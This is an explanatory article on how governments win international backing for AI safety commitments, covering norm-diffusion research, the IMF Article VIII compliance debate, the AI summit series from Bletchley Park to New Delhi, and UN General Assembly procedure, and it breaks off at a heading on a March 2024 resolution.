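# How governments build international support for AI safety commitments

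## What international support is and how to measure it

International support for an AI safety commitment is the backing that other governments give to a promise or rule proposed by one government or a group of governments. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system, the system malfunctions or its makers lose control of it. A commitment is a government's stated promise to do or not do something, such as testing powerful AI models before their release. The government that proposes the commitment and asks others to join is its sponsor. Support can range from sending a minister to a conference to letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, so the number of supporters alone is a poor measure of how much support there is.

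### Why governments look for backing abroad

A model trained in one country can do damage in another, so a government that regulates only its own developers protects its citizens from only part of the danger. A strict national rule may also relocate risky work without stopping it, because AI companies tend to seek out more permissive jurisdictions, as Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*.

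Rivalry can also give a government that favours restraint a strong reason to want its rivals to accept the same limits. Suppose two states both host leading AI developers, and both would prefer a world in which everyone tests carefully to one in which nobody does. Each may still gain most if only the other slows down. Each knows this about the other, so both hurry. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. How strong the reason for shared limits is depends on facts that governments dispute. A government has good reason to act alone if careful testing takes little time and money, or if an accident would hurt the careless state first.

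A rule that many states keep is also harder for any one of them to drop. Some of the best evidence comes from monetary policy. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restricting payments abroad and found that governments broke it much more often when other countries in their region were breaking it. She argues that investors cannot easily punish a whole region at once, and that they learn little about a government from a breach when its neighbours are also breaking the rule.

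Government support is limited in a way particular to AI, because a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. Chesterman emphasizes this limit but adds that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise concludes that states still make the decisive choices on agendas, negotiation and implementation, although companies and civil society groups take part in AI diplomacy.

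### Terms

A binding commitment creates an obligation under international law, usually through a treaty. A government first signs the treaty and then ratifies it, which formally makes the state a party and often involves a vote in parliament. A non-binding commitment, such as a declaration or a code of conduct, creates no legal obligation, though a government that abandons one may damage its reputation. Public agreement to a non-binding text is called endorsement. Chesterman describes the international response to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding".

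A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use the definition common among political scientists: "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". They explain that researchers can detect norms from the record of justifications they prompt governments to give. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them, because without one it would have had no need to explain. A norm can therefore exist while important states violate it, so researchers have to measure it separately from states' behaviour.

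Soft power is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for getting others to want what you want through attraction rather than threats or payment. A country whose scientists and regulators are admired abroad has some soft power when it proposes a testing standard. If it offers computer chips in return for a signature, it is using an inducement instead. Public diplomacy is a government's effort to influence the people of other countries rather than their governments, for instance through broadcasts, speeches and academic exchanges. A government can spend heavily on public diplomacy without making its country more attractive.

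### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, each with its own actors and motives.

In the first stage, emergence, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states of something most states do not yet believe. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and language that makes the problem visible. Their proposed norms also compete with existing ones.

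The second stage, the cascade, begins once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Those states then press the rest through praise and criticism, and sometimes through material rewards and penalties. Governments that join at this point want legitimacy at home and abroad, to belong, or to be well regarded. In the third stage, internalisation, which many norms never reach, people follow the norm out of training and habit and no longer argue about it. For example, hardly anyone now debates whether medics deserve protection in war.

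Finnemore and Sikkink call the point between a norm's emergence and its cascade the tipping point, and suggest that it rarely comes before about one-third of all states have adopted the norm. Their main case is women's suffrage. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, to give women the vote, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The norm against anti-personnel land mines spread far faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 "ratified" the Ottawa treaty that December, though they were almost certainly counting signatures, since the treaty had only just opened for signature.

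The claim concerns which states support a norm as well as how many. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their decision to back the ban in mid-1997 mattered more than the support of a country that had never made or used one. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree, since the norm spread even though the United States refused to join the land mine treaty.

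Finnemore and Sikkink give sponsors of an AI safety norm little reason to treat a third of United Nations members, about 65 of today's 193, as a target. They call their hypotheses tentative and acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it, so historians identify tipping points only afterwards. Critical states also matter more for rules on the most powerful AI models than they did for land mines. A testing rule that left out the United States and China would miss most of the developers it was meant for.

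Support for a norm also depends on its content. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to injury is short. Much of AI safety fits these conditions poorly, because the path from a training decision to a disaster is long and experts disagree about it. Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control fits them better, and Chesterman's review lists it among the red lines that seem to be gaining support.

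A country that joins a commitment late may be copying others, so its signature is weaker evidence of conviction than an early joiner's. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without that pressure. Simmons found similar imitation among IMF members. When the share of a region's countries accepting the payments rule rose by ten percentage points, this raised the rate at which others accepted it by about 31%.

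### What each kind of support costs

The table sets out eight forms of support, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Form of support | What the supporter gives up | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Attending a meeting | Officials' time | Whether it agrees with the sponsor at all |
| Endorsing a non-binding text | Some reputation if it later acts otherwise | Whether anything changes at home |
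| Co-sponsoring a draft United Nations resolution (adding its name before adoption) | The option of staying neutral | Whether it will act on the text |
| Voting in favour on the record | Goodwill with any powerful state on the other side | Whether it will act on the text |
| Creating a national body | Money, staff and political attention | Whether the body has powers, and whether the next government keeps it |
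| Changing domestic law | Legislative time and a fight with the firms affected | Whether officials enforce the law |
| Ratifying a treaty | Freedom to change course without breaking international law | Whether anyone would notice a breach |
| Accepting inspection | Secrecy, and the option of cheating quietly | Whether it will stay in |

This order is mostly a matter of judgement, but research bears directly on one comparison. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that ratifying a treaty is usually harder for a government than announcing the same policy, because ratification needs support from people who want to bind the government as well as people who like the policy.

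In other cases, the order can be reversed. Voting for an unopposed resolution is politically easier than co-sponsoring it, but voting against the wishes of a major ally can be much harder. A strict law on advanced AI places almost no burden on a country with no advanced AI developers. National bodies look solid, but governments can change them. Chesterman points out that the most prominent AI safety institutes, the British and American ones, were renamed within two years of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

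The sacrifice a government makes to join matters because it separates governments that mean what they say from those that don't. Both kinds will join if joining requires no sacrifice. Scholars call such a sacrifice a costly signal.

### Why signatures mislead

Counting signatures gives equal weight to states that gave up very different things, and it doesn't show what they did after signing. For example, a list of the countries bound by the IMF's rule against payment restrictions would not show how often each one restricted payments. In Simmons's study, the Dominican Republic was bound for all 31 years from 1967 to 1997 and had restrictions in place in every one of them. El Salvador was bound for the same period and restricted payments in 87% of those years, while 38 other members had perfect records. Simmons did not check whether the IMF had temporarily approved particular restrictions,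 so some of them may have been lawful.

Even a perfect compliance record doesn't prove that an agreement changed its members' behaviour. A state may keep its promise because it promised, or it may have promised because it already planned to behave that way. The second possibility is called the selection effect. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy do not, comparing the two groups afterwards is not a reliable way to measure the drug's effect.

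### The dispute over Article VIII

Simmons and von Stein both studied Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A member that accepts it must not restrict payments for trade and other current transactions, so that an importer can get the foreign currency to pay a foreign bill. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF offers no direct reward for it. The IMF publishes what each member does, so researchers can see who complies.

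Simmons used about 3,100 yearly observations on 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 to estimate the probability that a country would restrict payments in a given year. She controlled for its growth, balance of payments, reserves, the volatility of its terms of trade and the time since it last had restrictions. The probability was 0.87 for a country that had not accepted Article VIII and 0.69 for an otherwise identical country that had. This gap of 18 percentage points widened to about 27 points when a country was two years past its last restriction, and was almost zero after six years. Simmons concluded that a government that accepts Article VIII risks its reputation with investors if it later restricts payments, and that this risk matters most in the first, fragile years of openness.

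Von Stein used the same data to examine what countries did before they signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. During those four years, the future signatories' behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. IMF practice helps explain this, since the Fund urges a member to remove its restrictions before it urges the member to accept the obligation.

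Her method tries to account for causes that nobody can measure, such as a government's political will. It starts with an equation for a state's propensity to sign,

$$z^* = \theta + w\gamma + \mu$$

where $\theta$ is a baseline, $w$ stands for the measured influences, $\gamma$ for their weights and $\mu$ for everything unmeasured. A further equation gives the propensity to restrict payments,

$$y^* = \alpha + x\beta + \varepsilon$$

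which she estimates separately for signatories and non-signatories, with $\varepsilon$ again the unmeasured part. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are negatively correlated, then whatever hidden quality makes a state sign also makes it less likely to restrict, and an ordinary regression wrongly credits that quality to the treaty. Von Stein found a correlation of −0.53 for signatories. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which she could not distinguish from zero.

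With this correction, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the effect in the standard model to selection. She thinks Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because getting into a position to sign takes so much effort that governments that would not comply are kept out.

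Simmons and Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal. They accept that the treaty screens governments, but argue that this does not rule out its constraining them too. A government that made sacrifices to join still wants to avoid the embarrassment of reneging when conditions worsen. Nor do they see compliance before signing as a problem for their view, because a government may improve its conduct because it intends to sign, which would be an effect of the treaty.

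Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections are more damaging. One variable in von Stein's signing equation predicts signature almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. She also changed several things at once, including how the model handles the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins reran her model without the correction for selection, the first-year effect rose only from 13 points to 16, and the second-year effect was about two points even without it. Most of the drop she attributed to selection came from other modelling choices.

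They then matched each signatory with a similar non-signatory. They took 66 countries over a six-year window around signature and searched 1,634 possible comparison cases for ones with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated likelihood of signing. They used membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital as indicators of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments.

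| Comparison | Estimated effect of accepting Article VIII on restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw difference in von Stein's data (26% of signatory years against 76% of others) | 50 points |
| Simmons, measured causes held constant | 18 points, peaking near 27 |
| Von Stein, adjusting for unmeasured causes | 13 points at first, then close to zero |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched pairs | 24 points in the year after signing |

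The last figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points to 43, and between 19 and 24 of the 66 signatories were dropped because they had no comparable match. Matching also assumes that no hidden cause remains, which is the point in dispute, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. The exchange doesn't settle the size of the treaty's effect, but it does show that the naive comparison greatly overstates it, since every attempted correction cuts the 50-point figure by about half or more.

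Screening also has a weakness, because a signature is evidence only about the government that signed. Von Stein warns that Article VIII seems to constrain governments little once the conditions that led them to sign change. Later work by Warren and co-authors finds that compliance with Article VIII shifts when a country's executive moves left or right.

This dispute gives little reason to expect much from light commitments on AI. Article VIII had a gatekeeper, published data and legal force, and scholars still disagree about whether it changed much. A declaration that any government can quickly endorse does little to screen signatories and has fewer means of constraining them.

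### Four tests for a campaign

The number of states that join a commitment matters less than whether they include the ones it cannot work without. It also helps to check whether the same few countries join one initiative after another. According to Chesterman, the United Nations estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states belonged to none.

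The table of costs is a starting point for working out what states gave up by joining, but each state has to be assessed separately. The same agreement may require a real sacrifice from a country with large AI companies and nothing from one without them.

Support can be measured by what governments do after making a promise, especially when keeping it becomes inconvenient. This requires conduct that outsiders can observe and someone to record it, as the IMF did for payments. When a promise on AI has neither, the lack of known violations is not evidence of compliance.

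Governments that keep an AI safety commitment might have acted the same way without it. AI diplomacy has produced only a handful of agreements in a few years, too few for the statistical methods that von Stein and her critics used, but their reasoning also applies to single cases. For case studies, von Stein advises examining how a state behaved well before it signed and why it decided to sign. It also helps to compare that state with a similar one that did not sign. If the state that signed had already changed course, its signature did not cause the change, though the campaign to get it to sign may have. According to von Stein, much of the IMF's influence lay in bringing governments to the point where they were ready to sign.

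## Summits: whom to invite and what to ask for

A government can host a summit to ask others to endorse a commitment on AI safety. Britain did this in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have since held summits in the same series, which covers civilian AI (separate conferences cover military AI). No treaty or permanent organisation governs the series. Each host invites the guests, leads the drafting of a non-binding declaration and publishes it with the names of those that sign.

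### What the host decides

The guest list comes first because it limits what the host can ask for. If every guest is to sign a declaration, its commitments can be no stronger than the most reluctant guest will accept, so adding a guest can weaken the strongest possible text but never strengthen it. A small group of like-minded governments can promise more to one another, but it may leave out the states whose companies build the most dangerous systems, in which case the stronger commitments cover less of the danger.

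A host can avoid part of this trade-off because a summit declaration does not need unanimity. If one government objects to a sentence, the host can drop it to get that government's signature or keep it and go ahead without the signature. The better choice depends on whether the commitment can work without that government.

Only a few countries have companies that train the most powerful models, so a meeting about catastrophic risks from those models gives most governments little to do. Adding sessions on computing power, skills or energy to the agenda gives them a reason to attend, but those sessions compete with safety for time and for space in the declaration.

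The host then has to decide how much to put in the text. Foreign ministries can object to every added sentence, and the declarations from Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi are each only two or three pages long. A more ambitious host can divide the material among several documents and let governments choose which to sign, as South Korea did.

Governments can ask companies to sign promises of their own. Companies control the models, so they can promise things that a government could deliver only by passing a law. The risk is that governments then treat the companies' promises as a substitute for government commitments.

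Finally, the host needs to find a government to hold the next summit. A promise to keep working on something means more if ministers must report progress on a set date, although the next host is free to change the agenda.

Most of the negotiating is over before any leader arrives, and by the opening day the main open question is who will sign. For Paris, the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the member states' delegations had approved the text by 6 February, four days before the summit opened. For New Delhi, the draft dated 10 February in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) matches the final version almost word for word.

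### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain limited the 2023 AI Safety Summit to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It convened the meeting to identify next steps for developing them safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, not including Russia, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later.

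The hardest decision was whether to invite China. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Rishi Sunak's party, urged him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak treated China as a critical state, telling such critics that no serious strategy for AI could leave out any of the leading AI powers.

Britain limited the drawbacks of this choice by holding two kinds of meeting. All the countries took part in the first day's discussions and endorsed the declaration. A smaller group, without China, met on the second day and backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The two results are easy to confuse. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, writes that Britain persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign a commitment on testing before release. Cuéllar took part in the summit as head of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that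 advised the British organisers, but the official text does not support his claim. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories affirm that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but do not undertake to test anything themselves.

The signatories did accept a description of the danger. The declaration refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response.

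The declaration's wording shows how Britain got China, the United States and India to agree to it. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times. The text mentions a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which suited governments wary of regulation, and closing the digital divide, which suited developing countries. Signatories could adopt different policies "based on national circumstances". A government could endorse all of this without changing any law, so the declaration is better evidence that governments agreed on the problem than that they planned to act on it.

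Britain secured results that outlasted the meeting. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and studies their risks. The participants also backed a scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea, with Britain as co-host, kept safety on the agenda, added innovation and inclusivity, and divided the agreements among several documents. On the first day, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent to coordinate the work of their safety institutes. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Sixteen companies signed their own commitments.

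The ministers' statement contains the most specific safety promise by governments in the summit series. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the ministers promised to agree collectively on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. Their examples included models that can evade human oversight and models that help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons.

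Mexico and New Zealand signed the stronger promise, on thresholds, without having been on the Bletchley list, while Brazil, Ireland and China were on that list but did not sign. The stronger promise therefore had only one fewer country behind it. China's absence matters, however, because thresholds it has not accepted do not apply to its developers. China may have had reasons for not signing other than the threshold promise, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign the company commitments.

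Those commitments were firmer than anything the governments signed. The companies said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below them. But each company would set its own thresholds and so decide for itself how much danger to the public was too much. The ministers' promise mattered because shared government thresholds would have given outsiders a standard for judging the companies.

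### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave it a much wider agenda. It spent months preparing with India, its co-chair. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that met for seven months to find points of agreement on governance.

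Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the declaration, about twice as many signatories as at Bletchley. All 27 EU members signed, making up nearly half of the countries. The declaration's priorities include access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Safety takes up one short paragraph, in which the signatories praise the two earlier summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there" and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They made no commitments on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

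China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The American government did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British magazine for lawyers. Vice President JD Vance's speech offers some indication of them. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. These remarks explain his dislike of regulation better than they explain the refusal, since the declaration imposed no regulations. The administration may have objected to the text's support for international governance, or to its language on sustainability and gender equality, but this is inference.

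Britain gave reasons for not signing the declaration. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street said on the day that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She added that Britain agreed with much of it and had signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another minister, Clark, told Parliament that British negotiators had worked hard for wording that balanced opportunity with security.

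If these explanations are sincere, France could not easily have satisfied both governments. More detail on global governance would have addressed Britain's complaint but would probably have made the text harder for the Trump administration to sign. The broad agenda attracted many new signatories but did not keep two governments that had endorsed both earlier texts.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and built it around development and access to AI. Reports differ on how many signed the summit's declaration because countries kept joining. Eighty-eight countries and organisations had endorsed it by 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The 91 are 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural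 Development, a United Nations agency. The list published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not include Nigeria, South Africa or Thailand, which had all signed in Paris.

The United States and China both signed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Governments this hostile to one another can endorse the same text only if it requires very little of them. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". The closest it comes to safety is a section on secure and trusted AI, in which the signatories "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" and of industry-led voluntary measures. Elsewhere they mostly "take note" of platforms, playbooks and principles. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

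The United States signed a day after its delegation had seemed to rule out signing anything of the kind. On 20 February, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the delegation, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The government does not appear to have explained publicly why it then signed.

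The text and the setting suggest some reasons why the United States signed the New Delhi declaration. Signatories agreed to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents sovereignty as the alternative to global governance. The declaration also leaves out the plans for a United Nations dialogue and scientific panel on AI that the Paris signatories had reaffirmed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. Refusing India's declaration that same week would have been awkward, and signing it required no change in American policy.

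The British signature is harder to explain, because the reasons Britain gave for not signing in Paris in 2025 also apply to the New Delhi declaration. Britain objected that the Paris text lacked clarity on global governance and had too little on national security. The New Delhi text is even less clear on global governance, and has nothing on national security beyond the security of AI systems. British ministers may have expected less of a summit about development, or may not have wanted to reject a text that the United States had joined.

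The companies' promises changed as well. In New Delhi, they promised to share insights about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Both are useful, but they have little to do with the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

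| Summit text | Countries signing | Notable absences | Main safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 (29 from October 2024), plus the EU | Russia | Recognition of possible catastrophic harm; joint study of risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27, plus the EU | China, Brazil | A promise to agree thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58, plus the EU and African Union Commission | United States, Britain | A note of earlier voluntary commitments |
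| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89, plus the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye | Recognition that the security of AI systems matters |

Only nineteen countries signed all four summit texts, counting New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration late. They include Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. The only texts that both countries signed, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi, left each government to decide what, if anything, to do.

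### What became of the Seoul thresholds

To deliver on the Seoul promise, governments would have had to settle several questions. If a model helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon, for example, they would need to agree how much help counts as severe, given what the group could already learn from textbooks and search engines. They would then need a test to measure this help and a rule for what a developer must do when a model exceeds the limit. In Seoul, the ministers listed factors that an assessment "may include", such as a model's capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable uses. They set no limit, and aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the French summit.

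The Paris declaration contains no threshold and no report on progress towards one. Its signatories only noted that earlier summits had produced voluntary commitments. The New Delhi signatories did not mention thresholds. No summit in the series has been held since, so as of October 2026 the governments have not fulfilled their promise in any summit text. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that voluntary commitments had failed to hold governments or developers to account. The minister's reply, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was about the flexibility of a Council of Europe treaty and did not mention thresholds.

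Some governments have adopted a different kind of threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how American and European rules, and a Chinese draft law, single out models for extra scrutiny according to the amount of computation used to train them. Officials can use such a threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to determine when a model is too dangerous to release, which the ministers had undertaken to define. The American rule was also short-lived, because President Trump revoked the order containing it in January 2025.

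The change of American government cannot be the only explanation for the failure. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that France had begun planning a different kind of summit before Trump's election, and that in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose models. Those rules were likely to cover Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former minister under President Macron. France therefore had its own reasons not to press the promise it inherited as host. The ministers had also set themselves a hard technical problem, with no penalty for leaving it unsolved.

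### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes have fared better, although their purpose has narrowed. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to make their institutes' technical work compatible. In autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members included Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, France, Australia and the EU, but not China.

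Some researchers hoped this would lead to much more. In September 2024, Belfield set out a path from the network to an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The institutes would first evaluate frontier models together. Governments would then use the summits to develop common safeguards, and later begin monitoring compliance and testing data centre inspections. He expected this to take years or decades.

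The members soon moved away from that path. After the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission, as quoted by Kraus, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An institute with that task is unlikely to help found an international inspectorate. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

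Kraus acknowledges that the British change might be mostly branding, and in mid-2025 he found several institutes still testing for AI threats together. A British minister still listed partnerships with other countries' institutes in June 2026. Joint measurement has probably survived because governments can do it while disagreeing about regulation. The American government can help develop tests for whether a model assists hackers without accepting that a bad result should block the model's release. Any future threshold would depend on this science, but nobody in the network is responsible for setting one.

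### Cheaper and quieter alternatives

Japan has gathered support without holding a new negotiation each year. During its 2023 G7 presidency, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code covers testing for biological threats, among other things. In May 2024, Japan launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, made up of governments from 49 countries and regions that support the process.

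Joining the Friends Group requires little of governments because the code is addressed to developers. Members express support for what companies should do but take on no duty to make them do it. They give up about as little as they would by endorsing a summit declaration. But the text already existed when they joined, so a new member cannot weaken it, and a later host cannot replace it with a declaration about something else. Kraus notes that the AI statement G7 leaders issued at their 2025 summit does not contain the word "safety", but developers could still follow the 2023 code. The group's weakness is that China is outside it and the countries most likely to join are those already comfortable with G7 leadership.

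Singapore's strength is the range of groups it works with. It is one of the nineteen countries that endorsed all four summit texts, and it belonged to the group of ten in Seoul and to the institute network, alongside the United States. It also belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which takes part in American, Chinese and Indian initiatives so that no single power dominates. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study of 327 policy documents from four international forums, found this pattern and argues that such forums gain influence by convening debate rather than by owning the technology.

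In April 2025 Singapore used this position to bring together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for AI safety research. Two months earlier, the United States and China had disagreed over whether to sign the Paris declaration. Singapore made agreement easier by asking scientists for research priorities rather than asking governments to accept prohibitions. Its success shows that a host acceptable to both powers can get their experts to work on a safety agenda, but not that it could get a safety commitment from the two governments, which is harder.

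### Did the series lose its purpose?

Kraus treats the summits as part of a wider retreat, in which democracies that had taken AI risks seriously in 2023 had turned almost entirely to the benefits by 2025. The American government also describes this shift and claims some credit for it. Kratsios (2026) recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vance had sought in Paris to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The summit texts show the same change. Over fifteen months, governments acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, then promised thresholds, then issued a declaration that merely noted the earlier work. A year later they endorsed one that did not mention that work.

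Others think the summit series gained participants by addressing what most countries care about. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* quotes Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who credited India with rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China, and thought it good for the world that AI not look like one. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the New Delhi meeting as more of a trade show than a policy conference, but finds that safety was still part of the discussions. Governments that would never have attended a meeting about frontier risk may have heard about that risk in New Delhi.

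The signatory lists support the claim that a broad agenda increases participation for most countries, but not for the United States and China, the two that matter most to frontier safety. Both signed in Britain in 2023, when the agenda was devoted to safety, but the United States did not sign in France in 2025, when the agenda was broad. India's agenda was also broad, so breadth alone cannot explain why the United States signed again in New Delhi. The better explanations are that India asked signatories for less and that the American government wanted good relations with India.

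The case for a wide agenda also rests on the prediction that governments that keep attending will accept stronger safety commitments later. So far, the commitments have become weaker from summit to summit. The prediction could still come true if a serious accident changed what governments want, since officials who already know one another could then act faster. But a host that gives up safety language to keep governments attending accepts a weaker agreement now, and stronger commitments may never follow.

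Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It was one of the 27 countries whose ministers promised in Seoul to agree on thresholds, and as host it can decide whether to put thresholds back on the agenda.

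## Negotiating a text that many states will back

Summit hosts choose whom to invite, so a government that wants worldwide backing usually takes its text to the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are not legally binding. Sponsors seek them to establish wording that most governments have accepted and later negotiators can quote, or to secure a decision to set up a UN body.

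### From draft to adoption

The sponsor writes a first draft, often with a few allies, and takes it to other delegations in closed consultations. The delegations propose changes line by line, and the sponsor issues revised versions. Once it thinks the text is nearly settled, the sponsor submits the draft to the UN, which publishes it with the names of the states behind it. Other states can then add their names as co-sponsors. Some drafts go straight to the full General Assembly. Others go first to one of its six main committees, and the full Assembly takes the final decision weeks later. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions* records the Assembly taking such decisions in December 2024, on texts from the committee that handles economic and financial questions.

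The Assembly adopts a text by consensus if no delegation asks for a vote. Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote, and an ordinary resolution then passes if more states vote for it than against it, since abstentions do not count. One objector could block a text under a consensus rule, but in the Assembly it can only prevent unanimity. A sponsor with a safe majority can therefore pass its text without concessions, but it makes them to avoid a vote, because a text that fifty states opposed is poor evidence of a shared norm.

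Delegations can also try to change a draft at the last minute. When the Second Committee took up a text on information technology and development in 2024, the EU proposed an amendment to restore references to international law that had dropped out of the draft. It failed by 100 votes to 66. A US amendment, using wording that governments had already accepted in an earlier UN agreement, failed by 107 to 57. Opponents then forced votes on individual paragraphs and lost at least the first of those too. The committee still approved the whole draft without a vote, according to the UN's *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*, so someone who looked only at the outcome would count it as a consensus text.

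A government can also let a text pass and disown parts of it. According to a UN transcript from the General Assembly's 80th session, Argentina dissociated itself from every paragraph in any of the resolutions that did not fit its foreign policy, and promised to send the chair a note listing them. Consensus is therefore weaker evidence of support than co-sponsorship, because it shows only that no state thought its objections were worth forcing a vote.

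### The American resolution of March 2024

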